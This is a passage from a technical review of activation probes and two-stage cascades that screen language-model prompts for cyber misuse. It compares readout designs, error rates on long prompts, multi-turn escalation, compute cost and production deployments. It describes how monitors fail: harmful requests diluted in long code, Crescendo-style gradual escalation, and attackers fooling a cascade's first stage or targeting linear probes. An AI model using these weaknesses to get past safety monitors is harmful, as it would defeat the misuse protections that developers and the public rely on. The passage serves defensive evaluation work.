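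The attention probe caught 28 attacks and flagged no harmless prompts. Its query evidently gave the request enough weight in some prompts but too little in most. Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax partly to reduce attention's false alarms on long prompts, but in their results this probe's problem is missed attacks.

The moving average isn't affected by dilution, because a few high-scoring tokens in a row can raise an alarm. It missed only 4 attacks, although its weights came from the same kind of training as the mean's. But it flagged 110 of the 812 harmless prompts (13.5%), compared with 1.0% of short coding prompts. If errors occurred independently at the short-prompt rate throughout the long prompts, it would have flagged far more of them, so the false alarms are probably concentrated in certain kinds of code.

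The selected probe differs from the moving average in having a small neural network, ten attention heads and a wider window, and in using the same rule in training and testing. Results with MultiMax, which replaces the windows with single-token maxima, suggest that the training matters more than the window. Testing with MultiMax hardly changed the results of a probe trained on windows, but a probe trained with ordinary attention flagged 44% of harmless prompts when tested with MultiMax.

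A likely reason is that training with ordinary attention barely penalises a high value on a token with little weight. MultiMax ignores the weights, so such a value can determine the result. Training on windows penalises more of these values, because the weights within each window add up to one even if every token in it would get little weight in the full prompt.

MultiMax adds up one maximum per head, and each maximum tends to rise with prompt length. Suppose a head's values on harmless tokens are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The highest of 1,000 values is about 3.2 on average, and the highest of a million is about 4.9. Going from 1,000 to a million harmless tokens therefore adds about 16 to a ten-head score and about 32 to a twenty-head score. Real heads share the same hidden states, and training can shrink their values, so the number of heads may not fully explain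 the jump from 7.8% to 82.1%. MultiMax results also varied widely between training runs.

An automated search also produced a design that uses maxima. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final design combines the highest and lowest values of each feature over the prompt. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Its weights were trained on short prompts, but the design itself was adapted to long text because the search score included missed attacks among long prompts.

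Language models used as classifiers can also miss attacks in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4%.

### Conversations that turn harmful gradually

A user can also approach a harmful request in steps. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes an attack called Crescendo, which escalates through innocuous requests so that no single turn looks unsafe.

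The harmful synthetic conversations in the Gemini study begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and end with explicitly malicious ones. The harmless conversations develop similarly but never become malicious. The study's percentages are consistent with 259 harmful and 61 harmless conversations.

| Probe | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
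| Linear mean | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Moving average | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Rolling-means attention (selected) | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, read with MultiMax | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 20.9% | 9.8% |

The moving average flagged 46 of the 61 harmless conversations. It also flagged 16.8% of single harmless questions about cybersecurity. If a conversation had eight such questions, each with an independent 16.8% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

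1 − (1 − 0.168)⁸ = 77%

Kramár and colleagues don't report how many turns the conversations have, but the calculation shows that taking the maximum across messages can turn a moderate error rate per message into a very high one per conversation.

The mean has the opposite problem, because the harmless early turns pull the score down. Attention does much better on conversations than on the long prompts. The harmful turns probably make up a larger share of a conversation than a short request does of a million-token prompt, so the query doesn't need to be as selective.

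No probe both caught most harmful conversations and flagged few harmless ones. The two that missed fewer than 10% of harmful conversations flagged over 70% of harmless ones. The selected probe missed fewer harmful conversations than the attention probe but flagged 7 of the 61 harmless ones, compared with the attention probe's 2. With so few harmless conversations, the 95% confidence intervals for these false-positive rates are wide (about 6% to 22% and 1% to 11%), so the difference may be due to chance.

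The training data may explain some of these errors. It contained only 41 harmful conversations, and the researchers made training conversations by joining single-turn exchanges. A probe could learn to recognise the joins or the format instead of escalation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) identifies a similar risk in tests on AI agents, where a probe can rely on position, length or formatting instead of the injected text it is meant to detect.

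### Combining evidence from several turns

Suppose a user names a company in the first message and asks in the third how to get past a login page. Either message could come from an administrator, and only the combination suggests an attack. To detect it, the language model or the probe has to combine the two messages.

Attention lets a language model carry information from the first message in a conversation into the hidden states of the third. If those hidden states represent the fact that the user is attacking someone else's system, a probe can detect the attack from the third message alone. Otherwise, the probe has to retain evidence from the first message.

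Unlike a plain maximum, MultiMax can add up evidence from two places in a conversation, because its heads can pick different messages. But it could give the same high score to a harmful conversation and to a harmless one in which an administrator mentions an employer and later asks how a well-known attack worked. To tell them apart, the probe needs information about how the two messages are related.

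Earlier messages can also make a suspicious question look harmless. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the detector JDPI on each user message, first alone and then with the user's earlier messages. Both tests counted a conversation as flagged if JDPI flagged any turn. Adding the earlier messages reduced missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2% and false positives from 51.2% to 22.0%. A probe on a running conversation gets this context automatically, but a system that processes each new message separately does not.

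Alfano and colleagues compared three ways for a probe to use earlier text in long sessions with AI agents. The sessions had a median length of about 19,000 tokens, and the probes were trained on similar sessions. One probe scored each token separately, another used attention pooling over all the text so far, and the third used a recurrent network. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10%, scaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

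| Probe | Detecting harm anywhere in a session | Locating harmful chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate token scores | 0.939 | 0.835 |
| Attention pooling | 0.930 | 0.786 |
| Recurrent network | 0.950 | 0.884 |

The choice of probe made little difference in detecting whether a session contained harm, but a large difference in locating the harm. Attention pooling was worst at locating it, probably because it cannot discard earlier tokens, so its score can rise slowly when harm begins and stay high after it ends. A recurrent network can avoid this by learning to overwrite what it has stored.

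A readout that retains evidence from earlier text can also flag later harmless text. The recurrent probe flagged 21.0% of harmless chunks in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of chunks in wholly harmless ones. Some of these alarms may be correct, because Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged chunks and found that many seemed to contain harm their labels had missed. Scores on later chunks matter little if a service ends the session after one alarm, but they matter if it is meant to answer harmless follow-up questions. A maximum over the whole conversation is unsuitable for the second kind of service because the score can never fall.

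### How the error weights change the ranking

Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates from nine test sets into one figure:

E = (sum of wᵢ × eᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the error rate on test set i. The stated weight wᵢ is 5 for each of the five sets of attacks, 2 for each of the two sets of harmless cybersecurity prompts, and 50 for each of the two sets of ordinary prompts. An extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks on a set of attacks. A set's size doesn't affect its weight, so the 61 harmless conversations count as much as a set with hundreds of examples.

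The published totals don't follow from these weights. The linear mean's miss rates add up to 294.2 points, its false positive rates on cybersecurity prompts to 19.6, and those on ordinary prompts to about 1.55. This gives

(5 × 294.2 + 2 × 19.6 + 50 × 1.55) / 129 = 12.3%

but the published figure is 6.18%, which matches a weight of 2 on missed attacks. An appendix gives results for weights of 1, 2 and 50, but those totals match a weight of 0.4 on missed attacks. The table compares the published totals with ones recalculated from the stated weights and the published error rates.

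| Classifier | 5, 2, 50: published | 5, 2, 50: recalculated | 1, 2, 50: published | 1, 2, 50: recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.1% | 1.32% | 1.6% |
| Rolling-means attention, read with MultiMax | 2.50% | 3.6% | 0.95% | 1.6% |
| Rolling-means attention (selected) | 2.64% | 4.2% | 0.88% | 1.6% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 7.3% | 0.94% | 2.1% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 5.35% | 7.0% | 2.34% | 3.1% |
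| Linear mean | 6.18% | 12.3% | 1.63% | 3.8% |
| Moving average | 8.63% | 8.5% | 3.90% | 4.2% |

In the published totals, reducing the weight on missed attacks moves Gemini 2.5 Flash from first place to eighth among the classifiers. It also brings attention almost level with the selected probe, even though attention now misses 92.2% of long attacks. The recalculated totals change less. Flash and both rolling-means probes are almost tied at 1.6%, and attention is still behind. The discrepancy matters most when comparing the mean with the moving average. The mean does better in the published totals under both sets of weights, but the moving average does better when the totals are recalculated with the stated weights of 5, 2 and 50.

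Kramár and colleagues first set the weight to 1, then raised it to 5 because too many attacks got through. The weights also affect which threshold and training run they select, so changing them changes the error rates. On long prompts, raising the weight cut the moving average's miss rate from 4.8% to 1.7% but increased its false positive rate from 4.2% to 13.6%. For the 20-head MultiMax probe, misses fell only from 0.9% to zero, while false positives rose from 23.4% to 82.1%. A threshold that suited short prompts but not long ones probably caused many of these probes' false positives.

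A stricter threshold helped much less with conversations. The moving average still flagged 67.2% of the harmless ones and now missed 13.1% of the harmful ones, so its scores don't separate the two groups well.

The choice of training run can affect false positive rates more than the threshold does. With the lower weight on missed attacks, a 20-head rolling-means probe read with MultiMax flagged about half as many short ordinary prompts, but its false positive rate on long ones rose from 6.5% to 19.3%. A stricter threshold on the same probe cannot raise any false positive rate, so the lower weight must have led to the selection of a different run.

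### Training on long prompts and testing on short ones

The attention probe did much better when Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in its training. It then missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, about the same as the selected probe. Its published overall error was 2.38%, slightly below the 2.50% to 2.64% of the leading new designs, but training it took far more resources. It still missed 29.3% of harmful conversations, compared with 35.9% without long training prompts, so they did little to help it detect gradual escalation.

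Attention probes also do well on short texts when the training and test data come from the same source. Kramár and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B to test their designs on public classification datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics. Across the nine datasets they tabulate, the median AUROC was 0.983 for attention and for AlphaEvolve's final design, and 0.979 for the ten-head MultiMax and rolling-means probes. These results don't measure detection of unsafe prompts, but they show that the designs built for long prompts have no advantage on short texts.

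The linear mean scored 0.815 on these datasets, compared with 0.951 for a logistic regression in earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. These settings may also have weakened the linear mean in the cyber-attack tests, but they can't explain its failure on long prompts, because the moving average uses the same training method and caught almost all of the long attacks.

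### How certain the ranking is

The differences among the best designs are too small to rank them. Kramár and colleagues simulated repeating their selection from 100 training runs. The selected probe beat the short-trained attention probe in over 99.6% of the repetitions, but beat AlphaEvolve's design in only 51% and the rolling-means probe read with MultiMax in 48%.

These simulations vary the training runs but not the test prompts, so they leave out the uncertainty from small test sets. The selected probe missed 7 of 231 long attacks, and the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate, about 1.5% to 6.1%, includes the moving average's 1.7%. The researchers also chose which probe to highlight after comparing test results. The long-prompt results cover one kind of misuse and one language model, and aren't broken down by where the request appears in the code.

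### The final token in long prompts

The main comparison doesn't include a final-token probe, and no 2026 study appears to have tested one on prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Guan and colleagues limited texts to 1,536 tokens. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reads the last token of an added question about whether the input is malicious, but covers only single-turn inputs. Alfano and colleagues' "last-token" probe scores the current token throughout a session, so their results don't show how well a probe that reads only the final token works on very long prompts.

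Mohammad tested a detector that reads the last token by adding 10 to 200 harmless tokens after jailbreak prompts, which lowered its F1 score from 86.3% to 81.5%. The loss is modest, but 200 tokens is a very short addition.

The closest evidence on longer text comes from guard models that classify their input from its last token. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful samples in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard-model configurations. Average recall on harmful samples fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768 words. When copies of the harmful sample filled the whole text, recall fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length.

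Chen and colleagues measured the last token's attention to the harmful passage in six of the models. As the text grew 128-fold, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. In a plain mean, a passage of constant size would have lost 99% of its weight. The last token therefore resists dilution much better than a mean, but not well enough to keep recall high. When Chen and colleagues restricted the last token's attention to the harmful passage, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

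A final-token probe could do worse than these guard models, which were trained to find harmful text, because it depends on the attention of a model trained for other tasks. But it could also do better, because it can use weak signals in the hidden state that don't affect the model's own output. The Gemini test prompts would allow a direct comparison, because they place the request at the start of the code, near the end and at the very end. A final-token probe might catch the requests at the end and miss those at the start, so a test would need to report each position separately.

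## Compute, delay and two-stage monitoring

On a million-token prompt, a final-token probe computes one score, while a probe that scores every token computes a million. But the language model has to process all million tokens in either case, which takes so much more compute than the probe that the choice of readout barely affects the total. The readouts differ more in the resources needed to train them and in how early they can flag an unsafe prompt.

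### Counting the operations

A linear score takes about 2d operations, one multiplication and one addition for each of a hidden state's d coordinates. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. For Llama-3.3-70B, with a width of 8,192, a score takes 16,384 operations and the model's own work on the token takes about 140 billion. These are the totals for a 1,000-token prompt and a probe on one layer:

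| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Final-token score | 16,384 |
| Mean pooling, averaging the hidden states first | 8.2 million |
| A score for every token | 16.4 million |
| Attention pooling with one head | 32.8 million |
| The language model's own processing | 140 trillion |

Attention pooling needs two dot products per token, one with the query vector and one with the value vector. McKenzie and colleagues list half as much computation, which seems to cover only one of the two. Even with both, attention pooling adds only one operation for every 4 million the model performs.

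More elaborate probes need more compute. Kramár and colleagues pass each hidden state through a two-layer network of width 100 before scoring it. On hidden states as wide as Llama's, that network and ten attention heads would take about 1.7 million operations per token, which is 100 times as many as a linear score needs but only about 0.001% of the model's own computation.

The probe's share of the compute shrinks as prompts get longer. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.3-70B needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ × T + 1.3 × 10⁶ × T² operations for T tokens, where the second term comes from attention. At 100,000 tokens the two terms are almost equal, so the model uses nearly twice as many operations per token as on a short prompt, while the probe uses the same number per token.

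A probe that reads all L layers needs about 2Ld operations per token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemma 3 27B, to which they attribute 46 layers and a width of 4,096, for a total of about 377,000. Those dimensions don't match Google's documentation. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, prints the model's structure, which has 62 layers and hidden states 5,376 numbers wide. The number 4,096 is the width of the query projection inside each attention layer. The corrected count is

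2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624

This is 77% higher, but it doesn't change the conclusion. A separate classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 12,000 times as many as the probe. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion. If every operation costs the same, a service that spends $1 million running the model would spend about $12 scoring every token at every layer. Saving compute at run time is therefore a weak reason to read only the last token.

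### A running update for attention pooling

Attention pooling appears to need a lot of compute if a system must update its score after every token. The weights must add up to one, so each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Recomputing the average from the beginning at every position of a 100,000-token text would mean processing about 5 billion tokens, counting repeats.

Kramár and colleagues show that a probe can avoid this. Let u_t = q·h_t be how well token t matches the query, and s_t = v·h_t its score. The pooled score is a weighted sum divided by a sum of weights, and each new token simply adds one term to each sum:

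N_t = N_(t−1) + e^(u_t) × s_t

Z_t = Z_(t−1) + e^(u_t)

The pooled score is N_t / Z_t, plus the bias. In this form the sums can overflow, since e⁸⁹ is already too large for a standard 32-bit number. The remedy is to keep the largest match so far, m_t, and divide both sums by e^(m_t). When a larger match arrives, the probe rescales the old sums:

m_t = max(m_(t−1), u_t)

N_t = N_(t−1) × e^(m_(t−1) − m_t) + e^(u_t − m_t) × s_t

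Z_t = Z_(t−1) × e^(m_(t−1) − m_t) + e^(u_t − m_t)

The scaling factor cancels in the ratio. Suppose three tokens have matches of 1, 3 and 2 and scores of −2, 6 and −2. After the first token, N is −2 and Z is 1. The second token raises the maximum from 1 to 3, so the probe multiplies the old sums by e⁻², or 0.135, before adding the new terms. This gives N = 5.73, Z = 1.14 and a pooled score of 5.05. The third token brings N to 4.99 and Z to 1.50, for a pooled score of 3.32, which matches the full formula.

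Each head therefore needs three stored numbers, however long the text. Kramár and colleagues' own version needs only two, the current average A and the logarithm of the unscaled sum of weights. They write the update as

A_t = A_(t−1) + β_t × (s_t − A_(t−1))

where β_t is the new token's share of all the weight so far. This has the same form as the exponential moving average, except that β_t usually shrinks as the text grows. After 10,000 tokens that match the query equally well, the next one has a share of about 1 in 10,000, which is why attention pooling responds slowly to harm that starts late.

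The method requires the same query for every token, and it doesn't extend to probes with several layers of attention pooling. The other readouts are simpler to update. A mean needs a running total and a count, a moving average needs its current value and the highest value so far, and a rolling window of M tokens needs the last M scores.

### Storage and training

The readouts differ far more in what a developer must store for training. A final-token probe needs one hidden state per prompt, and a mean probe needs one averaged vector, because the average doesn't depend on anything the probe learns. Attention pooling and max pooling need every token's hidden state, because which tokens count most can change during training.

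At two bytes per number, a hidden state from Llama-3.3-70B takes up 16 kilobytes. Storing one hidden state per prompt for a training set of 70,000 prompts would take 1.1 gigabytes. If the prompts average 1,000 tokens, storing a hidden state for every token would take 1.1 terabytes for one layer and 92 terabytes for all 80.

Small collections of hidden states are cheap to store. McKenzie and colleagues kept 414 gigabytes of datasets and hidden states online for less than $10 a month. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving hidden states to disk for single-layer probes because this makes new designs quicker to try. A probe on many layers needs many times more storage, so running the language model again during training can be more practical.

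The moving-average probe in Cunningham and colleagues' representation re-use study avoids most of this overhead, because it trains on averages and scores individual tokens only at inference. The hidden states of individual tokens vary much more than their averages, so the researchers had to penalise large weights more heavily, with a penalty strength of 10,000 compared with 100 for probes trained on last tokens.

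Long prompts make the difference much larger. At Llama's width, the hidden states of one million-token prompt take up about 16 gigabytes at one layer. Moving such data, rather than the probe's arithmetic, caused the 22-fold increase in training cost that Kramár and colleagues report. Searching over many designs and starting points would multiply that increase. With a final-token probe, the language model would still have to process every long prompt once, but the probe's training data would then fit easily in memory.

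### The price of a suffix

A suffix probe reads only one token, but it takes more compute than any of the pooled linear probes because the full language model has to process the added suffix. Cunningham and colleagues add a question about biological harm that is about 90 words long, or perhaps 120 tokens. This adds 12% to the work on a 1,000-token prompt, 3% on a 4,000-token prompt and 0.1% on a 100,000-token prompt.

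In one study's table of approximate compute requirements, the suffix probe adds 3% to the compute needed to run the monitored model, while the mean and moving-average probes each add 0.1%. The study describes the 0.1% figures as illustrative because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model. The true figures are probably much lower, since scoring every token on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B adds about 0.00001%. The moving-average probe was about as accurate as the suffix probe, so the suffix probe's extra tokens did not clearly improve accuracy.

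With slightly more compute, a developer can retrain a copy of the model's last layer to answer the suffix question. Cunningham and colleagues put the compute overhead at 4.25%, and the retrained layer's accuracy was close to that of a separate classifier with a 25% overhead.

### When the score is ready

A final-token probe cannot score a prompt until prefill reaches the last token. Mean-pooled and attention-pooled scores also have to wait until then, because later tokens can still raise or lower them. A max-pooled score cannot fall as more tokens are processed, so the system can stop processing the prompt once the score crosses the threshold.

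The time saved by scoring every token depends on how the system runs prefill. If it processes a short prompt in one pass, the hidden states of all tokens at a given layer become available together, so scoring each one gives no earlier warning. If it splits a 900,000-token prompt into chunks of 10,000 tokens, the monitor can catch a harmful request in the first chunk and stop after about 1% of the prompt, but it saves nothing if the request is at the end. The overall saving is small because only flagged prompts stop early. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and harmful prompts are no longer than others, stopping all of them immediately saves at most 0.01% of the compute.

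Cunningham and colleagues compared several methods for single-stage checks on prompts, and of these, only the methods with a suffix may delay the first output token. A small separate classifier can run in parallel with the main model. When a system monitors replies, a probe has another advantage because it can score each token as the model generates it, while a separate classifier lags by at least one pass. Early detection is also more useful when monitoring replies, since it can stop a harmful answer before the user has received all of it.

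### What a first stage must catch

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes some cases to a more expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of harmless prompts that reach the second. They ignore harmful prompts here because these make up so little of ordinary traffic. If the second stage costs as much as the monitored model and f is 5%, a moving-average probe as the first stage gives a total of 5.1% of the model's cost, and a suffix probe gives 8%.

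Suppose a probe sends 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones to a second stage, which flags 90% of the harmful prompts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and its false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. In a million prompts of which 100 are harmful, the probe alone would raise about 50,000 false alarms and the cascade about 500. But even a perfect second stage couldn't raise the recall above 95%, because it never receives the other 5% of harmful prompts.

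A developer choosing a first stage should therefore compare recall at false positive rates of perhaps 5% or 10%, not 0.1%. The readouts can rank differently at these rates. On the HH-RLHF conversations, for example, mean pooling beat the last token only at higher false positive rates. On the long prompts in the Gemini study, the mean-pooled probe would have escalated almost none of the attacks to a second stage, while the moving average would have escalated nearly all of them. The moving average's false positive rate of 13.6% is too high for blocking prompts but may be acceptable for escalating them.

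Escalating long prompts, however, takes a lot of compute. Suppose 1% of a service's prompts have 900,000 tokens and the rest have 1,000. If the probe escalates 13.6% of the long prompts and 1% of the short ones, only 1.1% of all prompts reach the second stage, but they contain 12% of the tokens. A probe whose false-alarm rate rises with prompt length can therefore lose much of the compute that two-stage monitoring saves.

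Attackers may also concentrate on the weaker stage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who makes the first stage confident that a prompt is harmless can bypass the second. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues are less confident, citing earlier research in which targeted attacks fooled linear probes, although such attacks often require access to the model's internals.

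### How much cascades save

The published cascades differ in what they escalate and in what they use as the baseline for cost, so their savings aren't directly comparable.

| Study | First stage | Second stage | Share escalated | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Attention probe | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | Two- to threefold |
| Cunningham and colleagues, representation re-use | Moving-average probe | Classifier as large as the monitored model | Varied | Over tenfold |
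| Kramár and colleagues | Rolling-means attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% or 3% | About fiftyfold |
| Cunningham and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++* | All-layer linear probe | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | About fortyfold |

McKenzie and colleagues rank conversations by probe score, send those closest to the median to a language model, and average the two scores. Sending 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama model worked as well as running that model on every conversation. Although Gemma-3-1B alone did worse than the probe, it still improved the combined result. No cascade beat the best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B running on every conversation.

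The routing rule works because half of the test conversations are high-stakes, which puts the median score near the boundary between the classes. In traffic where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the median prompt is ordinary. Harmful prompts would score near the top, so the rule would not escalate them. A service would instead have to escalate prompts that score above or near a threshold.

In the representation re-use study, Cunningham and colleagues used two-stage cascades to cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The best first stages were the moving-average probe and the retrained last layer, and the probe was better when compute was limited to less than 5% of the largest model's. Some cascades slightly outperformed the largest classifier. The two stages make different mistakes, so the first can remove harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.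 Cunningham and colleagues caution that this gain may not hold against people who adapt their attacks to the first stage.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags prompts that score above the upper one, and leaves the rest to Gemini. To find the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to Gemini. They then assign prompts to the probe from the two ends of its score range, choosing at each step the end that adds less error per Gemini call saved. This can reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Gemini is wrong. Some budgets would require switching at random between two pairs of thresholds, which an attacker could exploit by sending the same prompt repeatedly, but the policy with the lowest error needs no randomness.

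Their cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The cost figure is uncertain because they give the share of escalated prompts as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same, those shares would mean a 12-fold or 33-fold saving. A 50-fold saving would require a share of 2%, or escalated prompts that are shorter than average. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap. They also produced the published curves by varying the thresholds on the test data, which favours the cascade somewhat.

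### From separate classifiers to a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* shows most clearly what a probe adds to a cascade, because Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade without one. The first stage of that cascade was a separate model that used a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. A probe in place of the first-stage model added almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, which cut the total about eightfold, to roughly 0.055.

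The 40-fold reduction is relative to an older system that ran a single classifier on every exchange. About a factor of three comes from a newer, more efficient classifier, and the rest comes from the two-stage design. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe therefore contributes information to the final decision as well as saving money.

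In a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on it, the final system flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would reach the classifier and 500 would be flagged. The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but the paper's comparison gives flag rates of 0.073% for a later version of that system and 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. The final system uses much less compute than that cascade but flags slightly more traffic.

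The flag rate doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many of the exchanges were harmful. The evidence on missed attacks comes from people paid to break the system, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the cascade without a probe, a rate equivalent to about 1.7 in 198,000. The results suggest that the eightfold reduction in compute didn't make the system much weaker, but they don't show that the probe made it more robust.

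### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic both use probes in their products. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they don't say which of their designs Google chose. Cunningham and colleagues say their cascade guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic has since extended the approach to cybersecurity. Probes monitor three categories of cyber misuse on Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to vetted partners, according to *Section 3*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the developer's safety report). The security company NeuralTrust describes a two-stage system for Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained language model. Claude Fable 5 probably uses the same design, because Anthropic states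 that Opus 5's safeguards match Fable 5's except for one change related to finding vulnerabilities in source code.

Detailed public figures on escalation and flag rates still seem to come mainly from the Sonnet 4.5 test, in which the probe scored every token.
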